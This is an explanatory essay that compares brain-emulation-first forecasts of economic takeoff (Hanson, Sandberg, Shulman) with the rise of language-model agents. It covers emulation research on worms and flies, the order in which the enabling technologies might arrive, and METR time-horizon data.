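# Brain-emulation-first forecasts of economic takeoff, and how far they apply to language-model agents

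## What is a brain emulation, and what did the emulation-first forecasts say?

A brain emulation, or em, is software that reproduces a particular person's brain closely enough to behave as that person would. Older texts call it an "upload". Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, but from the 1990s on, a few writers tried to work out what would happen to the economy if emulations arrived before any other human-level machine intelligence. The most persistent was Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. He expected cheap copying of these minds to make the world economy grow many times faster than it ever has, with no single company or government controlling the process.

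Forecasts of this kind are emulation-first forecasts. So far, the machines that do skilled office work are instead language-model agents, which no one made by scanning a brain. As with emulations, anyone who has the software and a free computer can run another copy, and the forecasters thought this property was decisive. Whether the forecasts apply to language-model agents depends on the forecasters' argument, which starts from what an emulation is.

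### Running a brain on a computer

Hanson explains brain emulation by comparing it to moving old software to a new computer. Suppose a company depends on a program that runs only on an obsolete computer. Its programmers could watch the program run, guess how it works, and write a new one that behaves the same way. Or they could write an emulator, which is software that makes a new computer behave like the old one. The old program then runs unchanged, and no one has to understand it, a process programmers call porting. Hanson compares ordinary AI research to rewriting the program and brain emulation to porting it.

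A brain emulation would require three technologies, Hanson told Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, an interview for *Scientific American*. The first is a scan of a particular brain with enough spatial and chemical detail to show each cell's location, type and connections. The second is a set of mathematical models, one for every type of brain cell. Gizmodo's report of an earlier conversation with Hanson explains that each model must take a cell's incoming signals and calculate both its outgoing signals and the changes inside it. Without those internal changes, an emulation could react but not learn. The third is computers cheap and parallel enough to run the models for all the cells at once. Once connected to real or virtual eyes, ears, hands and a mouth, the emulation should answer a question or do a job as the scanned person would have.

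Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, gave the idea a stricter form. They describe a system by a state x, which changes from one moment to the next under a rule f, given inputs I, and which produces outputs O:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system simulates the first if it produces nearly the same outputs when given the same inputs and started in nearly the same state. It emulates the first only if it also follows the same internal rule f, though its states may be labelled differently. A chatbot tuned to write letters in somebody's style would at best simulate that person.

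The definition is too strict if taken literally, because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so that a tiny error in the starting state grows until the emulation no longer matches the original. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, under which the model's errors need only be smaller than the noise that a living brain tolerates. An emulation that met this standard would do something the person might well have done, though not exactly what the person would have done.

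Nobody has shown that brain emulation is feasible. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, argued that good enough cell models should exist, because physics and biochemistry work locally and with finite detail and because brain states are stable against small disturbances, though he allowed that the models might be hard to find. Sandberg and Bostrom say that engineers could emulate a brain from a database of its parts and the rules by which those parts change, without a theory of how the whole produces intelligence, but they call this a hypothesis, though an important one. The economic forecasts don't depend on whether an emulation would feel anything, because employers pay for what a worker does, and an emulation would act like the original, including acting as if it had feelings.

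### The main texts

The best-known early description of brain emulation is in *Mind Children* (1988), a book by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. In it, a robot surgeon replaces a patient's brain with a computer simulation, one layer at a time. Moravec wrote mainly about robots that engineers would design, and he proposed the operation as a way for people to keep up with them.

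Hanson, who thanked Moravec for comments on his drafts, wrote about how emulations would affect the labour market in a 1994 article for the futurist magazine *Extropy*. He reasoned that since a copied adult needs no childhood or schooling, the population of emulations would explode and wages would fall, while total wealth would rise.

Sandberg and Bostrom wrote their roadmap after a May 2007 workshop at Oxford, where Hanson and specialists in neuroscience, scanning and computing discussed the engineering. The participants deliberately left out social and economic consequences. Sandberg and Bostrom referred readers to Hanson for the economics.

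Shulman (2010) added politics to the forecasts in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*. He argued that groups of copies whose members accept deletion for the good of the group would outcompete emulations that look after themselves. Hanson (2016) devoted a book, *The Age of Em*, to a single scenario. He assumed that emulations are cheap and repeatedly applied textbook results from economics, physics and other fields. When he had to choose a value, he picked the most likely or the simplest.

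### What they predicted

Six of the predictions are definite enough to compare with events.

- Output doubles in weeks or months. The doubling time of the world economy, meaning the time that total output takes to double, is now about fifteen years, according to *Book Review* (2016), a long essay on Hanson's book at the blog Slate Star Codex. Hanson's own estimate for an emulation economy is a few weeks, and Shulman wrote of "every few weeks or less". The 1994 article has no such figure. Hanson claimed there only that the number of emulations could grow as fast as factories turned out brains and bodies for them, if someone paid.
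- Wages fall to near subsistence. A subsistence wage just covers the cost of keeping a worker running, which for an emulation means renting hardware and paying for utilities such as power and cooling. In *The Age of Em* almost all wages end up within roughly a factor of four of that cost by the time a thousand scanned people compete for jobs and engineers have found a thousand useful adjustments to their minds. Humans with ordinary bodies can no longer earn a living and depend on what they own.
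- Minds run far faster than ours. The speed-up factor is the number of times faster than a human brain that a machine mind runs. Hanson's typical emulation has a speed-up factor of 1,000, and so lives through a year in under nine hours.
- A few people supply the whole workforce. All the copies descended from one scanned person form a clan. Hanson's number for the successful clans has varied. In 1994 he thought the first few dozen people scanned might fill almost all jobs, in the book a thousand clans earn most of the wages, and in an interview with Klein (2016), in *Q&A With Robin Hanson*, he spoke of copies of "the best few hundred humans".
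- Many powers go on competing. The usual word for this is multipolar: several independent centres of power exist, and none can rule the others. Hanson's emulations work for rival firms and crowd into a few large city-states, and he thought it quite unlikely that an AI in one small place would suddenly take over the world. Shulman was less sure. Loyal copies could staff an army, a police force and a civil service, he pointed out, and that would make a single world power easier to set up.
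- The workers are recognisably human. Engineers who do not understand a brain cannot redesign it, so emulations keep the habits of the people they came from. They would get angry, fall in love and strive for status, as Hanson told Fitch in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*.

### In what sense this is gradual

Takeoff is the period in which machine intelligence goes from minor to dominant in the economy. Hanson told Klein that the emulation revolution, once it appeared, could happen within five years, and that the era it opened might last only a year or two before something else replaced it. Although that is extremely fast in calendar time, writers on AI often call his view a gradual takeoff, referring to where the growth happens. In an economy-wide takeoff, many firms and countries speed up together because they trade and imitate whatever works, whereas in a local takeoff one project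 outgrows the rest of the world.

The best-known advocate of a local takeoff was Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson summed up Yudkowsky's view as the belief that someone will soon find a design that quickly takes an artificial mind from "seriously stupid to super wicked smart". The two debated this at length, and the institute published the exchange as a book (MIRI 2013). Part of Hanson's answer, given in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, is that intelligence consists of many tools, none of them fully general, and that it improves as industry does, through many small advances. If he is right, no single discovery will put one project far ahead of the rest of the world.

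Faster growth makes it harder for a takeoff to spread before one country gains a large lead. Suppose that output doubles every three weeks and that one country starts twelve weeks before its rivals. By the time they begin, its economy has doubled four times and is sixteen times its old size. Shulman warned that, with doubling times of perhaps weeks, a large advantage in productivity could quickly give a single nation a preponderance of economic and military power. An economy-wide takeoff therefore requires not only open trade and willing imitators but also rivals that catch up within a few doubling times, however short those are.

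### Forecasts with an "if" in them

Hanson told Klein that his book describes the world "if this is the first kind of cheap human level AI", and every prediction in the list above depends on that condition. He expected emulations to reach skilled work first because he thought AI was the harder problem. Language models did so first, which counts against that expectation but not against his account of what emulations would have done to wages or growth, since a conditional forecast goes untested if its condition is not met.

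Hanson told Fitch that he was describing the new era in equilibrium, after the transition, because an equilibrium is easier to analyse. He also assumed competition and little regulation. He assumed that emulations are hard to modify, so an owner can switch one on or off, copy it, erase it, run it fast or slow, and do little else. He compared choosing assumptions for ease of analysis to looking for one's keys under the lamppost, and said that theorists generally work like that.

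Hanson did not claim much certainty either. When Fitch said that Hanson gave odds of less than one in a thousand that the forecast was completely accurate, Hanson did not dispute the figure. A book with guesses about everything from cooling pipes to swear words is almost bound to be wrong somewhere, even if its main lines are right. His numbers are higher on looser standards. He told Horgan that the em scenario had at least a one percent chance of happening. In a passage from the book that *Book Review* reproduces, he expected the analysis to be useful in at least 30% of future situations given his key assumptions, and in at least 10% without them.

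Some steps of the reasoning require a brain emulation, while others apply to any software that can do a skilled person's job. The prediction of falling wages follows from cheap copies and competition among them, so it doesn't require an emulation. The prediction that the workers will fall in love does, because it depends entirely on their being made from scans of human brains.

In 1994, Hanson advised readers to spread their assets so that a collapse in wages would not ruin them, and added in a footnote that the same strategy would work if AI came before uploads. But he also wrote that the upload era would end once human-level AI became competitive on hardware costs, and that many of the consequences he had described might then no longer apply. The investment advice applies in both cases because it concerns who gets hurt when labour becomes cheap, whatever the cause. His warning covers the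 consequences that depend on the workers being people.

### Language-model agents

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developer starts with a neural network, a very large web of simple calculations whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The developer trains the network by adjusting these numbers until it predicts well how passages from books, websites and computer code continue, then trains it further by rewarding useful answers and correct solutions. Training takes months on thousands of chips and is expensive, but the developer pays for it only once per model. Anyone who has the resulting parameters can load them onto as many machines as they can afford. Each running copy is called an instance.

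A language-model agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. An instance of the model reads and writes tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word, and it writes them one at a time. To make an agent, programmers put the model inside a loop. The model receives a task and writes an instruction, such as to open a web page or run a piece of code. The surrounding program carries out the instruction and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The model then writes another step, and the loop continues until the task is done or the budget runs out.

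Language models fit neither half of Hanson's comparison with old software, because their developers neither worked out how intelligence operates and wrote it down nor ported it from a person's brain. All instances of one model start from the same parameters, much as all copies in a clan start from the same scan. But the parameters come from the writings of millions of people, and an instance does not pick up where any one person left off, with that person's memories, career and character.

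## Why were emulations expected before other human-level AI, and what came instead?

In his 1994 article, Hanson expected emulations before other human-level AI because he guessed that computers with roughly the power of a human brain would come first, then workable models of brain cells, and last a program that people had written from scratch to be as intelligent as a person.

Sufficiently powerful computers come first because hardware improves steadily whether or not anyone understands the mind. Hanson suggested in a footnote that the computers of 1994 might already be powerful enough to run a slow AI that had little to do with the physical world, such as a contract lawyer, but the software for it did not exist.

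Software comes last because he thought writing it might be "one of the hardest design tasks we confront". The brain is among the most complex systems known, and understanding of it might keep advancing more slowly than the rest of technology. He accepted that programs would beat people at many particular tasks and that software was improving, since programmers in 1994 could do far more with a thirty-year-old computer than its first owners could. But he expected human labour to stay valuable, and therefore profitable to copy, as long as programs fell short of general human ability.

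Emulation comes in between because it requires less understanding. A synapse or a single cell has limited internal states and few ways of affecting its neighbours, so a researcher might learn to predict its behaviour without knowing what the brain as a whole is doing. Similarly, a programmer can port old software without understanding the whole program, but Hanson added that the programmer must understand the language it was written in. In a brain, that language is the rules its cells follow.

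So emulations come first if the rules for cells are easier to work out than the design of a mind, and if there is no third way to get intelligence into a computer. Hanson discussed only the first condition. His evidence that minds were hard to design was his impression after nine years of AI research, and he granted that many AI researchers disagreed.

### A century or more

Hanson told AI Impacts in September 2019 that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps several. His interviewers recalled that he had reached a similar figure in 2012 from AI researchers' estimates of their own progress. For example, if twenty years of research had taken one branch of AI a tenth of the way to human ability, the rest would take another 180 years at the same pace.

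Researchers asked to name a date for human-level AI tend to say it is forty or fifty years away, but Hanson distrusted those answers because they depend on how the question is asked. He recalled a survey in which the date people gave for computers being able to do almost everything was much earlier than the date they gave for most people losing their jobs. The two dates should be close, since employers would use the computers if they were cheaper.

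He also compared AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016, to the demonstrations that had amazed people during earlier booms in the 1930s, the 1960s and 70s, and the 1990s. He said an experienced researcher could list the simplifying assumptions that made Go easier than ordinary work. If progress is steady, not knowing when AI will arrive is also less alarming than it sounds. Suppose the average wait is two centuries. If AI could arrive at any moment in a single leap, the chance in any given year would be half a percent. If it has to arrive by small steps and the field is only halfway there, the chance of covering the other half in the next five years is much smaller.

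Seven years is too short to judge a century-long forecast, and language-model agents have not taken most people's jobs. But one of Hanson's reasons is weaker now. His complaint about simplifying assumptions was fair to AlphaGo, which could only play Go. The same training lets a language model draft a contract, correct a program and translate a letter, so its abilities do not depend on someone choosing a convenient game. Hanson also suggested tracking how fast machines take over American jobs, which is a better gauge than demonstrations.

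### Objections from the time

Moravec took emulation seriously but expected designed robots to come first. Yudkowsky also expected designed machines first, because anyone who found a good enough design for a mind would not need to wait for brain scanners.

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose proposed in *The Emperor's New Mind*, as Hanson summarised him, that non-local effects of quantum gravity may play an important part in the brain. If he is right, a model made of small units that affect only their neighbours leaves out something essential, and the emulation fails however good the scan. Hanson called this extremely unlikely. Emulation researchers have run into a more ordinary problem in an animal with about 300 neurons.

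### The worm

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 including neighbouring fields. These researchers record neurons in a living animal, map its brain's wiring (the connectome) after death, and fit a computer model to both. No one has yet recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once while distinguishing each neuron's individual signals.

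Biologists published the connectome of the roundworm *C. elegans* in 1986, after fifteen years of work that included much tracing by hand, but this wiring map alone has not been enough to emulate the worm on a computer. OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011, simulates the worm's cells, muscles and body. Its worm can crawl, but signals travel only from the neurons to the body, so the simulated brain receives no information about what the body touches. BAAIWorm, released in 2024, adds feedback from the body to the brain, and its virtual worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical as a real one does. However, it covers only 136 of the neurons and this one behaviour. Its makers also had to tune the connections until the network's activity resembled recordings, because few of the connections have been measured.

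Tuning is necessary because a connectome shows which cells touch but little of what passes between them. In one experiment that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, a team used light to switch on neurons in the worm's head and measured how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. Signals often took routes that the team could not have predicted from the wiring, because cells also release chemicals that act outside the synapses.

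In terms of Hanson's comparison, researchers have a copy of the program but don't yet know the language. Part of his argument still holds, since none of the missing measurements amounts to a theory of how the worm thinks. But his forecast that emulations would come first depends on good cell models being easier to find than a way to make intelligent software. Researchers have had the worm's wiring diagram for forty years and still lack many of these models.

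### The fly, and a disputed upload

The best evidence in favour of porting comes from the fruit fly, which has about 140,000 neurons. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of almost the whole adult brain, built from a connectome with more than 50 million synapses. Each model neuron adds up its incoming signals, slowly leaks charge, and fires when it reaches a threshold. Shiu's team set the model's one adjustable number, the overall strength of a synapse, so that sugar-sensing neurons would drive a feeding muscle's motor neuron at about 80% of its maximum rate.

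Despite being so crude, the model got 91% of 164 experimental predictions right. The tests included which neurons respond to tastes or to a touch on the antennae, and what happens when an experimenter silences some of them. Wiring and a rough rule for cells are therefore enough to predict much of what these circuits do. However, the model has no hormones or other slow chemical signals, and its neurons don't fire until someone stimulates them. Schons (2026) points out in *Building Brains on a Computer* that it also doesn't learn, court or fly as a real fly does.

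In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly walking, grooming itself and looking for banana, with a flickering picture of its brain shown alongside. A couple of days later, Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced on social media that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. The Decoder, in *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, reported the company's claim to have connected a complete brain emulation to a virtual body. The posts drew millions of views, according to Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation and has since called for agreed standards for such claims.

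The essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* explains that Eon had joined Shiu's brain model to an existing model of a fly's body. When the virtual fly touches sugar or gets dust on its antennae, the software activates the matching sensory neurons. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds, and the software then reads a few neurons that Eon picked by hand and translates their activity into commands such as "walk forward" or "groom". The body model's existing controllers for walking and grooming carry out the command. In a living fly, some 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord do this, and Eon simulated none of them. A script with three rules (groom if dusty, eat if there is sugar, otherwise walk) would have produced much the same video.

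Eon admitted most of this in its technical post, and warned against reading the work as proof that structure alone recovers a fly's behaviour. Andregg defended the word "upload" by saying that uploading comes in levels. The essay's objection is that, by that standard, Shiu's model was already a partial upload before Eon worked on it. Shiu also co-wrote the 2025 report, the field's main survey, and holds equity in Eon, according to the disclosures in the report's web edition, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*.

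In *The digital sphinx*, neuroscientists at the University of Washington responded to Eon by connecting a network based on the worm's wiring to a virtual fly body. They trained the layers between the two by trial and error until the fly walked. A worm has no legs, so the walking could hardly show that the brain model was faithful. The reviewers for the journal *eLife* agreed with the warning but not with every part of the argument. One asked whether a shuffled or random network would do as well. Another pointed out that worm circuits produce rhythms and walking needs a rhythm, so the combination may be less absurd than it looks.

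The dispute matters for any future claim to have emulated a mouse or a person. If part of a system has learned to produce the right behaviour, researchers cannot tell from that behaviour whether the brain model inside is accurate. They have to compare the model's internal activity with recordings from a living brain, and hardly any such recordings exist for large brains.

### Mice, people and the price of a scan

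Zanichelli and colleagues compare five animals, and progress falls away quickly with size.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Recordings of single neurons | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 300 | About ten complete | About half the neurons | Crawling, movement towards a chemical |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, checking under way | About 80% of the brain, at low speed | Separate circuits, such as one for eye movement |
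| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Complete for a female brain and a male nervous system | Roughly the upper third of the brain | Whole brain with simplified cells |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre of cortex | About a million cells | Pieces of cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, 0.00007% of the brain | Tiny volumes, in patients | Full-size trial run with guessed wiring |

Light scatters in brain tissue, so microscopes can record the activity of single cells only to a depth of about a millimetre. Zanichelli and colleagues see no foreseeable way to record every neuron in a mouse. Researchers would instead have to infer what the cells do from their shape, connections and chemistry. To learn how, they need to measure both activity and wiring in the same animals. In *A connectomics milestone*, Google Research announced a preliminary dataset with both measurements from a single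 zebrafish larva.

Cost is the main obstacle to mapping the brain's wiring. Tracing one neuron cost about $16,500 in the original worm project and costs about $100 in recent work on small animals. Mouse neurons are bigger and more branched, and checking the computer's tracing of one costs about $1,000. Even at $100 each, tracing the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. To map a human brain for around a billion dollars, the price would have to fall to one cent per neuron.

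The estimated cost of mapping a mouse's connectome, the full set of connections between its neurons, has begun to fall. In 2023 a report for the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, estimated that checking the map would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Schons now thinks the whole map could be made in five years for $100 million. One reason is PATHFINDER, a Google program that cuts the human checking by a factor of about 80. Another is a method that swells brain tissue until the synapses are visible under an ordinary light microscope. He estimates that the first human connectome would cost about $100 billion with today's equipment.

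Schons led the 2025 report and bases his own guesses at dates on trends and conversations with dozens of experts. He thinks a well-funded effort could produce an accurate emulation of a fly or a fish larva in three to eight years. If that works, a mouse might follow in the 2030s and a human in the late 2040s, though he says the human date could slip by 20 to 50 years. But before Eon's video, much of the fly research community thought a fly upload was probably decades away, according to *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*. By that essay's standard, an uploaded fly must be able to do everything the original could, which may explain some of the difference.

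Schons's human emulation would also be of little use in Hanson's economy. Schons expects the first emulations to be generic, without any particular person's memories or personality, because researchers will have to pool data from many brains. Unlike Hanson's copied adults, a generic brain might have to be educated before it could do a job.

### The route that the choice left out

Hanson was right about the hardware. His argument failed because training gave programmers an alternative both to writing a mind and to porting one.

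Developers need to understand the procedure that trains a network to predict text, but not how the trained network drafts a contract. Training therefore has the same advantage that attracted Hanson to porting, and it doesn't require anyone to work out how brain cells process signals. Researchers were already training small neural networks in 1994, but they lacked the computing power and the text to train one that could do a contract lawyer's work.

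Digital text was decisive for language models, and emulation has no comparable source of data. People had spent decades putting books, letters and programs on computers for reasons unrelated to AI. Developers can copy this text at almost no cost, and train a model by having it predict each word and checking the prediction against the actual word. Schons also compares the two, saying that language models had to take in the whole internet before they were useful and that brain models will need far more biological data than anyone has. At present a microscope can record about a million mouse neurons, taking about 20 readings a second from each. Recording every neuron in a human brain 200 times a second would produce 17.2 trillion readings a second, nearly a million times as many.

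Researchers have tried training networks directly on brain recordings, but they have too little data. One group used recordings from 284 worms to train networks that predict what a worm's neurons will do next. The predictions stay accurate for about 20 steps of 0.7 seconds each, or 14 seconds. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that reaching 180 steps, or about two minutes, would take recordings from about 8,400 worms.

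Funding probably widened language models' lead over emulations. Companies can already sell a language model that is right most of the time, and the revenue helps fund the next one. A partial emulation is worth very little to an employer. Hanson expected early brain models that got details such as hormones wrong to go mad or attempt suicide, and he thought large sums would flow only once emulations could do productive work. Emulation research therefore has to depend on grants and patient investors until it is almost finished.

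AI may now speed up brain research, as PATHFINDER does. Schons doubts that this will bring human brain emulation much closer, because the slow steps involve handling tissue, and chemistry limits their speed.

### Is a language model a port after all?

A defender of the 1994 argument could reply that language models also acquired human skill without anyone having to understand it, because they learned from text people wrote. On this view, Hanson was wrong only in expecting engineers to copy the brain itself.

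This reply is partly right. Hanson doubted AI because he thought people would have to understand intelligence before they could build it, and language models succeeded largely because they avoided that step. But the reply does not support his forecast that emulations would come first. He expected brain scanners and cell models to arrive before human-level software, and training on text needs neither.

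Text also records only a small part of the mind behind it. Zanichelli and colleagues imagine a language model trained on one person's diary, which could imitate the writer's style and opinions well. If asked about a childhood event the diary never mentions, the model would most likely make something up, whereas an emulation would either find the memory or report that it had none. Many brains could have written the same diary, so the model cannot learn from it which one did, however much training it gets. Adding other people's diaries helps the model write like people in general but does not supply what this writer left out.

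A language model learns first from what a great many people wrote down, but it can also discover methods that nobody showed it when developers reward it for correct solutions. This practice can extend its skills wherever a computer can check the answer. An emulation would instead start with one worker's abilities, including knowledge the worker never wrote down.

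## Would the transition have begun suddenly or by degrees?

Hanson generally expects technology to improve by many small steps, but in 1994 he wrote of a "sharp transition" because a company building a brain emulation would have almost nothing to sell until the emulation worked. Translation software, by contrast, can be sold while it is still poor and improved later. Once the emulation worked, the company would have a worker who could do most of what the scanned person could.

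### The threshold

Yudkowsky disagreed with Hanson about most of takeoff but agreed with him on this point. In their 2011 debate at the trading firm Jane Street, transcribed in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Hanson volunteered that brain emulation fitted Yudkowsky's fears better than most scenarios. He said an emulation is useless until it functions, but then it works as well as anyone in the room and its owner can make lots of copies. Yudkowsky restated this as a curve with a step in it, in which laboratories all over the world improve the technology bit by bit until one small improvement makes the emulation much better, and Hanson agreed with that description.

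Hanson compared the moment to decoding a radio signal from aliens, which is noise until someone finds the code and then reveals one technical secret after another. Yudkowsky compared thresholds of this kind to a telephone number, where dialing 90% of the digits correctly does not produce a partial connection.

The 2024 fruit fly model is a small example, since it predicts most experiments correctly but cannot control a fly through its daily life. One reason to expect the same problem in emulations of larger brains is that they use the same model for every cell of a given type, so a mistake in that model recurs throughout the brain at every moment.

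The transition might be more gradual than Hanson and Yudkowsky supposed. Living brains keep working through a fever or a few drinks, and an emulation whose errors were no worse than that could still do some kinds of work. But brains evolved to tolerate fever, and an engineer's mistakes may be of a kind they can't tolerate. The early models Hanson describes, which go mad because their hormones are wrong, would be more impaired than a person who has had a few drinks.

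In Hanson's forecast, the sudden start came from copying a whole brain, and he did not think that other software had such a threshold. In the same debate, he asked whether laptops would gain everything in a human head at once or slowly accumulate its many kinds of tricks. He expected slow accumulation for ordinary AI.

### From a working emulation to a cheap one

A working emulation does not change the economy if it costs more to run than anyone earns. Hanson described how the transition might unfold in a November 2008 blog post, *Emulations Go Foom*, which is also in the debate volume. He reasoned that exclusive rights to an emulation cheaper than most workers would be worth many trillions of dollars, so dozens of groups would try to build one once a project with a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. Most would fail within a decade. Eventually one group would make an emulation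 that was clearly sane and cooperative, and he found it hard to see how that group's lead could be much more than a year.

The leading group's main task would then be to cut costs. Its engineers would leave out one detail of the brain after another, checking each time that the emulation stayed sane. Hanson expected them to cut the cost by several factors of ten quite easily, but to find further savings much harder. Some group would start selling emulations once they cost well below the wages of a profession. Even then, it might need months or years to get regulatory approval and learn how to market them, and customers would have to reorganise their workplaces. In his 1994 article, Hanson adds that training could cause further delay, because people learn most jobs from their co-workers, and an emulation's first co-workers would be humans working at human speed.

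In Hanson's forecast, what emulations can do jumps suddenly, then their cost falls more gradually. *Billion Dollar Bots*, a guest post by the economist James Miller, describes an even slower early stage. Miller imagined a group with $300 million that rents computers at off-peak hours instead of buying them, which would let it use roughly $3 billion worth of hardware for a thousand hours. The emulation might need ten seconds to do one second of thinking, which would make it useless as an employee. But everyone would know that computers were getting cheaper, and would expect emulations to transform society within their lifetimes. Miller thought this expectation would radically change the world years before emulations did much work, and that governments would put trillions into the race to develop them.

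Shulman expected the costs to fall much faster, because the emulations could do the research themselves. In *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, his reply to Hanson, he considered the moment when an emulated engineer becomes cheaper than a human one. From then on, the project can expand its research staff by adding computers. He wrote s for the stock of knowledge, measured in researcher-years spent on improving emulations, h for the project's hardware, and e for the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Knowledge then grows at the rate

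ds/dt = h · e(s)

With h fixed, the pace of growth in knowledge depends on how quickly efficiency rises with knowledge. If e = ks, where k is a constant, doubling the knowledge doubles the efficiency. Knowledge then doubles every ln 2/(hk) units of time, and a project with ten times the hardware doubles its knowledge ten times as fast. Each doubling takes longer than the one before if efficiency rises only with the square root of s, and less time if it rises with the square of s.

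Shulman argued that steady growth requires a very specific relationship between knowledge and efficiency, and that the project can change h abruptly. A government could give the project a large share of the country's server farms, enough to run many millions of copies. A few thousand human engineers had been making good progress until then, so he expected millions of copies to cause explosive improvement.

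Hanson objected that selling emulations at a profit only makes a firm rich, and that any rich firm can pay for research, so the leader would not necessarily stay ahead. This is a stronger argument against a single winner than against a sudden transition, since an industry full of emulated researchers could also improve very quickly. Yudkowsky doubted that large efficiency gains would come easily. He argued that engineers who could make a mind a thousand times more efficient without driving it insane would know enough to upgrade it, and that the scenario would then no longer be about ordinary human minds running on computers. Hanson replied that he was measuring the gains relative to a first emulation, which would probably contain far more detail than it needed.

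### Which technology comes last

The order in which the scan, the cell models and the computers arrive makes a large difference to the start.

Suppose computing power is the last requirement to be met, after scans and cell models, and the first emulation runs as soon as some project can afford the $1 billion of hardware it needs. In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) takes $1 million as roughly the cost at which an emulation can compete with a person. If the price of computing halves every two years, the hardware will reach that level after ten halvings, or twenty years. A budget of $10 billion would buy ten emulations at the beginning of that period and about 10,000 at the end. If engineers also find ways to run an emulation with a hundredth of the computing, the wait falls to under seven years, which still gives people time to see the change coming.

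Now suppose that cell models come last. The brain and the computers are the same, but nobody works out how to model the cells until thirty years after a billion-dollar machine could have run the models. By then the price of that machine has halved fifteen times, to about $30,000. The same $10 billion buys some 330,000 emulations as soon as the first one works, each far cheaper than a human worker. Cheap computing power that is available before the software that can use it is usually called a hardware overhang.

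Hanson found the case where scanning came last less threatening, even though computers would also be cheap by then. He said in 2011 that people could see the price of a scan falling, and that a big consortium would pay for one once it was cheap enough. There is no similar way to tell when researchers are about to find the right cell model.

Sandberg tried to estimate how likely each order is. He simulated 100,000 possible futures. For each one, he randomly drew the level of detail an emulation needs, a budget between a million and a billion dollars, a path for computer prices, and dates for success in scanning and neuroscience. The emulation arrives when the last requirement is met. Computers came last in 56% of the futures, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. But when he used a different set of historical computer prices, computers came last in 32% and neuroscience in 51%. He called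 the percentages "highly model-dependent", and many of the inputs were his own guesses.

The difference between the cases is a more reliable result than the percentages. When computing power was the last requirement to be met, a million dollars could run at most one emulation at the start, and sometimes only a thousandth of one. When neuroscience or scanning came last, the results clustered below 1,000 emulations, but about a quarter reached several billion and about a tenth reached 10^16. Sandberg was unsure how plausible the most extreme cases were.

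Nick Bostrom pointed out in *Superintelligence* that the order also affects how much warning people get (the online discussion guide *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* summarises the passage). If computers are the only thing lacking, researchers can emulate small animals first, and anyone can work out when emulating a human brain will become affordable. Sandberg warned that if neuroscience is lacking, the breakthrough may come after so many years without visible progress that most people have stopped watching the field.

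He and Shulman had already applied this reasoning to AI in general in a 2010 talk, which Sandberg summarised in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). If the software is easy to write, the first human-level AI will arrive early, on the largest computer that anyone can afford, and the number of copies can grow only as fast as hardware does. If the software is hard to write, the AI will arrive late, when computers are plentiful, so the change will be abrupt. They thought it was hard to argue coherently for a transition that is both late and smooth.

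Hanson's expectations about the order seem to have changed. In his 1994 article he expected computers to be ready before cell models, which would make hardware cheap by the time emulation arrived and the transition sudden. He also warned that delaying emulation would probably make its arrival more sudden, since computers would keep improving in the meantime. By 2011 he thought it relatively unlikely that computing would be cheap when everything else was ready. This fits his 2008 post, in which the first emulations are expensive.

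Events since then look more like the 1994 order. Researchers still lack good models for many cells of a worm with 300 neurons, while companies have filled enormous data centres with chips for language models. If someone solved the cell-model problem tomorrow, a lot of hardware would already exist. It is uncertain whether that would be enough, because nobody knows how much detail an emulation needs. The physicist Richard Jones, whom the same discussion guide cites, argues that an emulation would have to include individual molecules and is therefore infeasible. Scanning could also still come last, since Schons estimates that a first human wiring map would cost $100 billion. Hanson's consortium scenario would then apply.

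### Language models were useful while they were weak

If a language model drafts a letter with two wrong sentences, the user can correct them and still save time. Nobody could repair a faulty brain emulation this way, because nobody can inspect it and tell which of its billions of cells are wrong. OpenAI was selling access to GPT-4 in 2023, when the model could reliably do only very short programming tasks. As later models improved, customers gave them longer tasks.

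As in the emulation scenario, every new language model arrives with a hardware overhang. Most of the computing that goes into a new model is used to train it, and the chips that trained it can then run a great many instances. Sandberg and Shulman assumed instead that an early human-level AI would take up nearly all the computing power its makers could afford. The overhang has caused no sudden shock so far because each new model has been only somewhat better than its predecessor, which was also available in large numbers.

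### How smooth has progress been?

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to a model. From the results it estimates the model's 50% time horizon, the task length, measured by how long skilled people take, at which the model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (released March 2023), 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (released August 2025). *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) gives at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

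This growth is fast and has sped up, but it shows no step like the one Hanson and Yudkowsky described. In METR's January table, the horizon doubled about every 196 days since 2019, and every 89 days since 2024. A correction METR published in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, which is small compared with a rise from minutes to hours.

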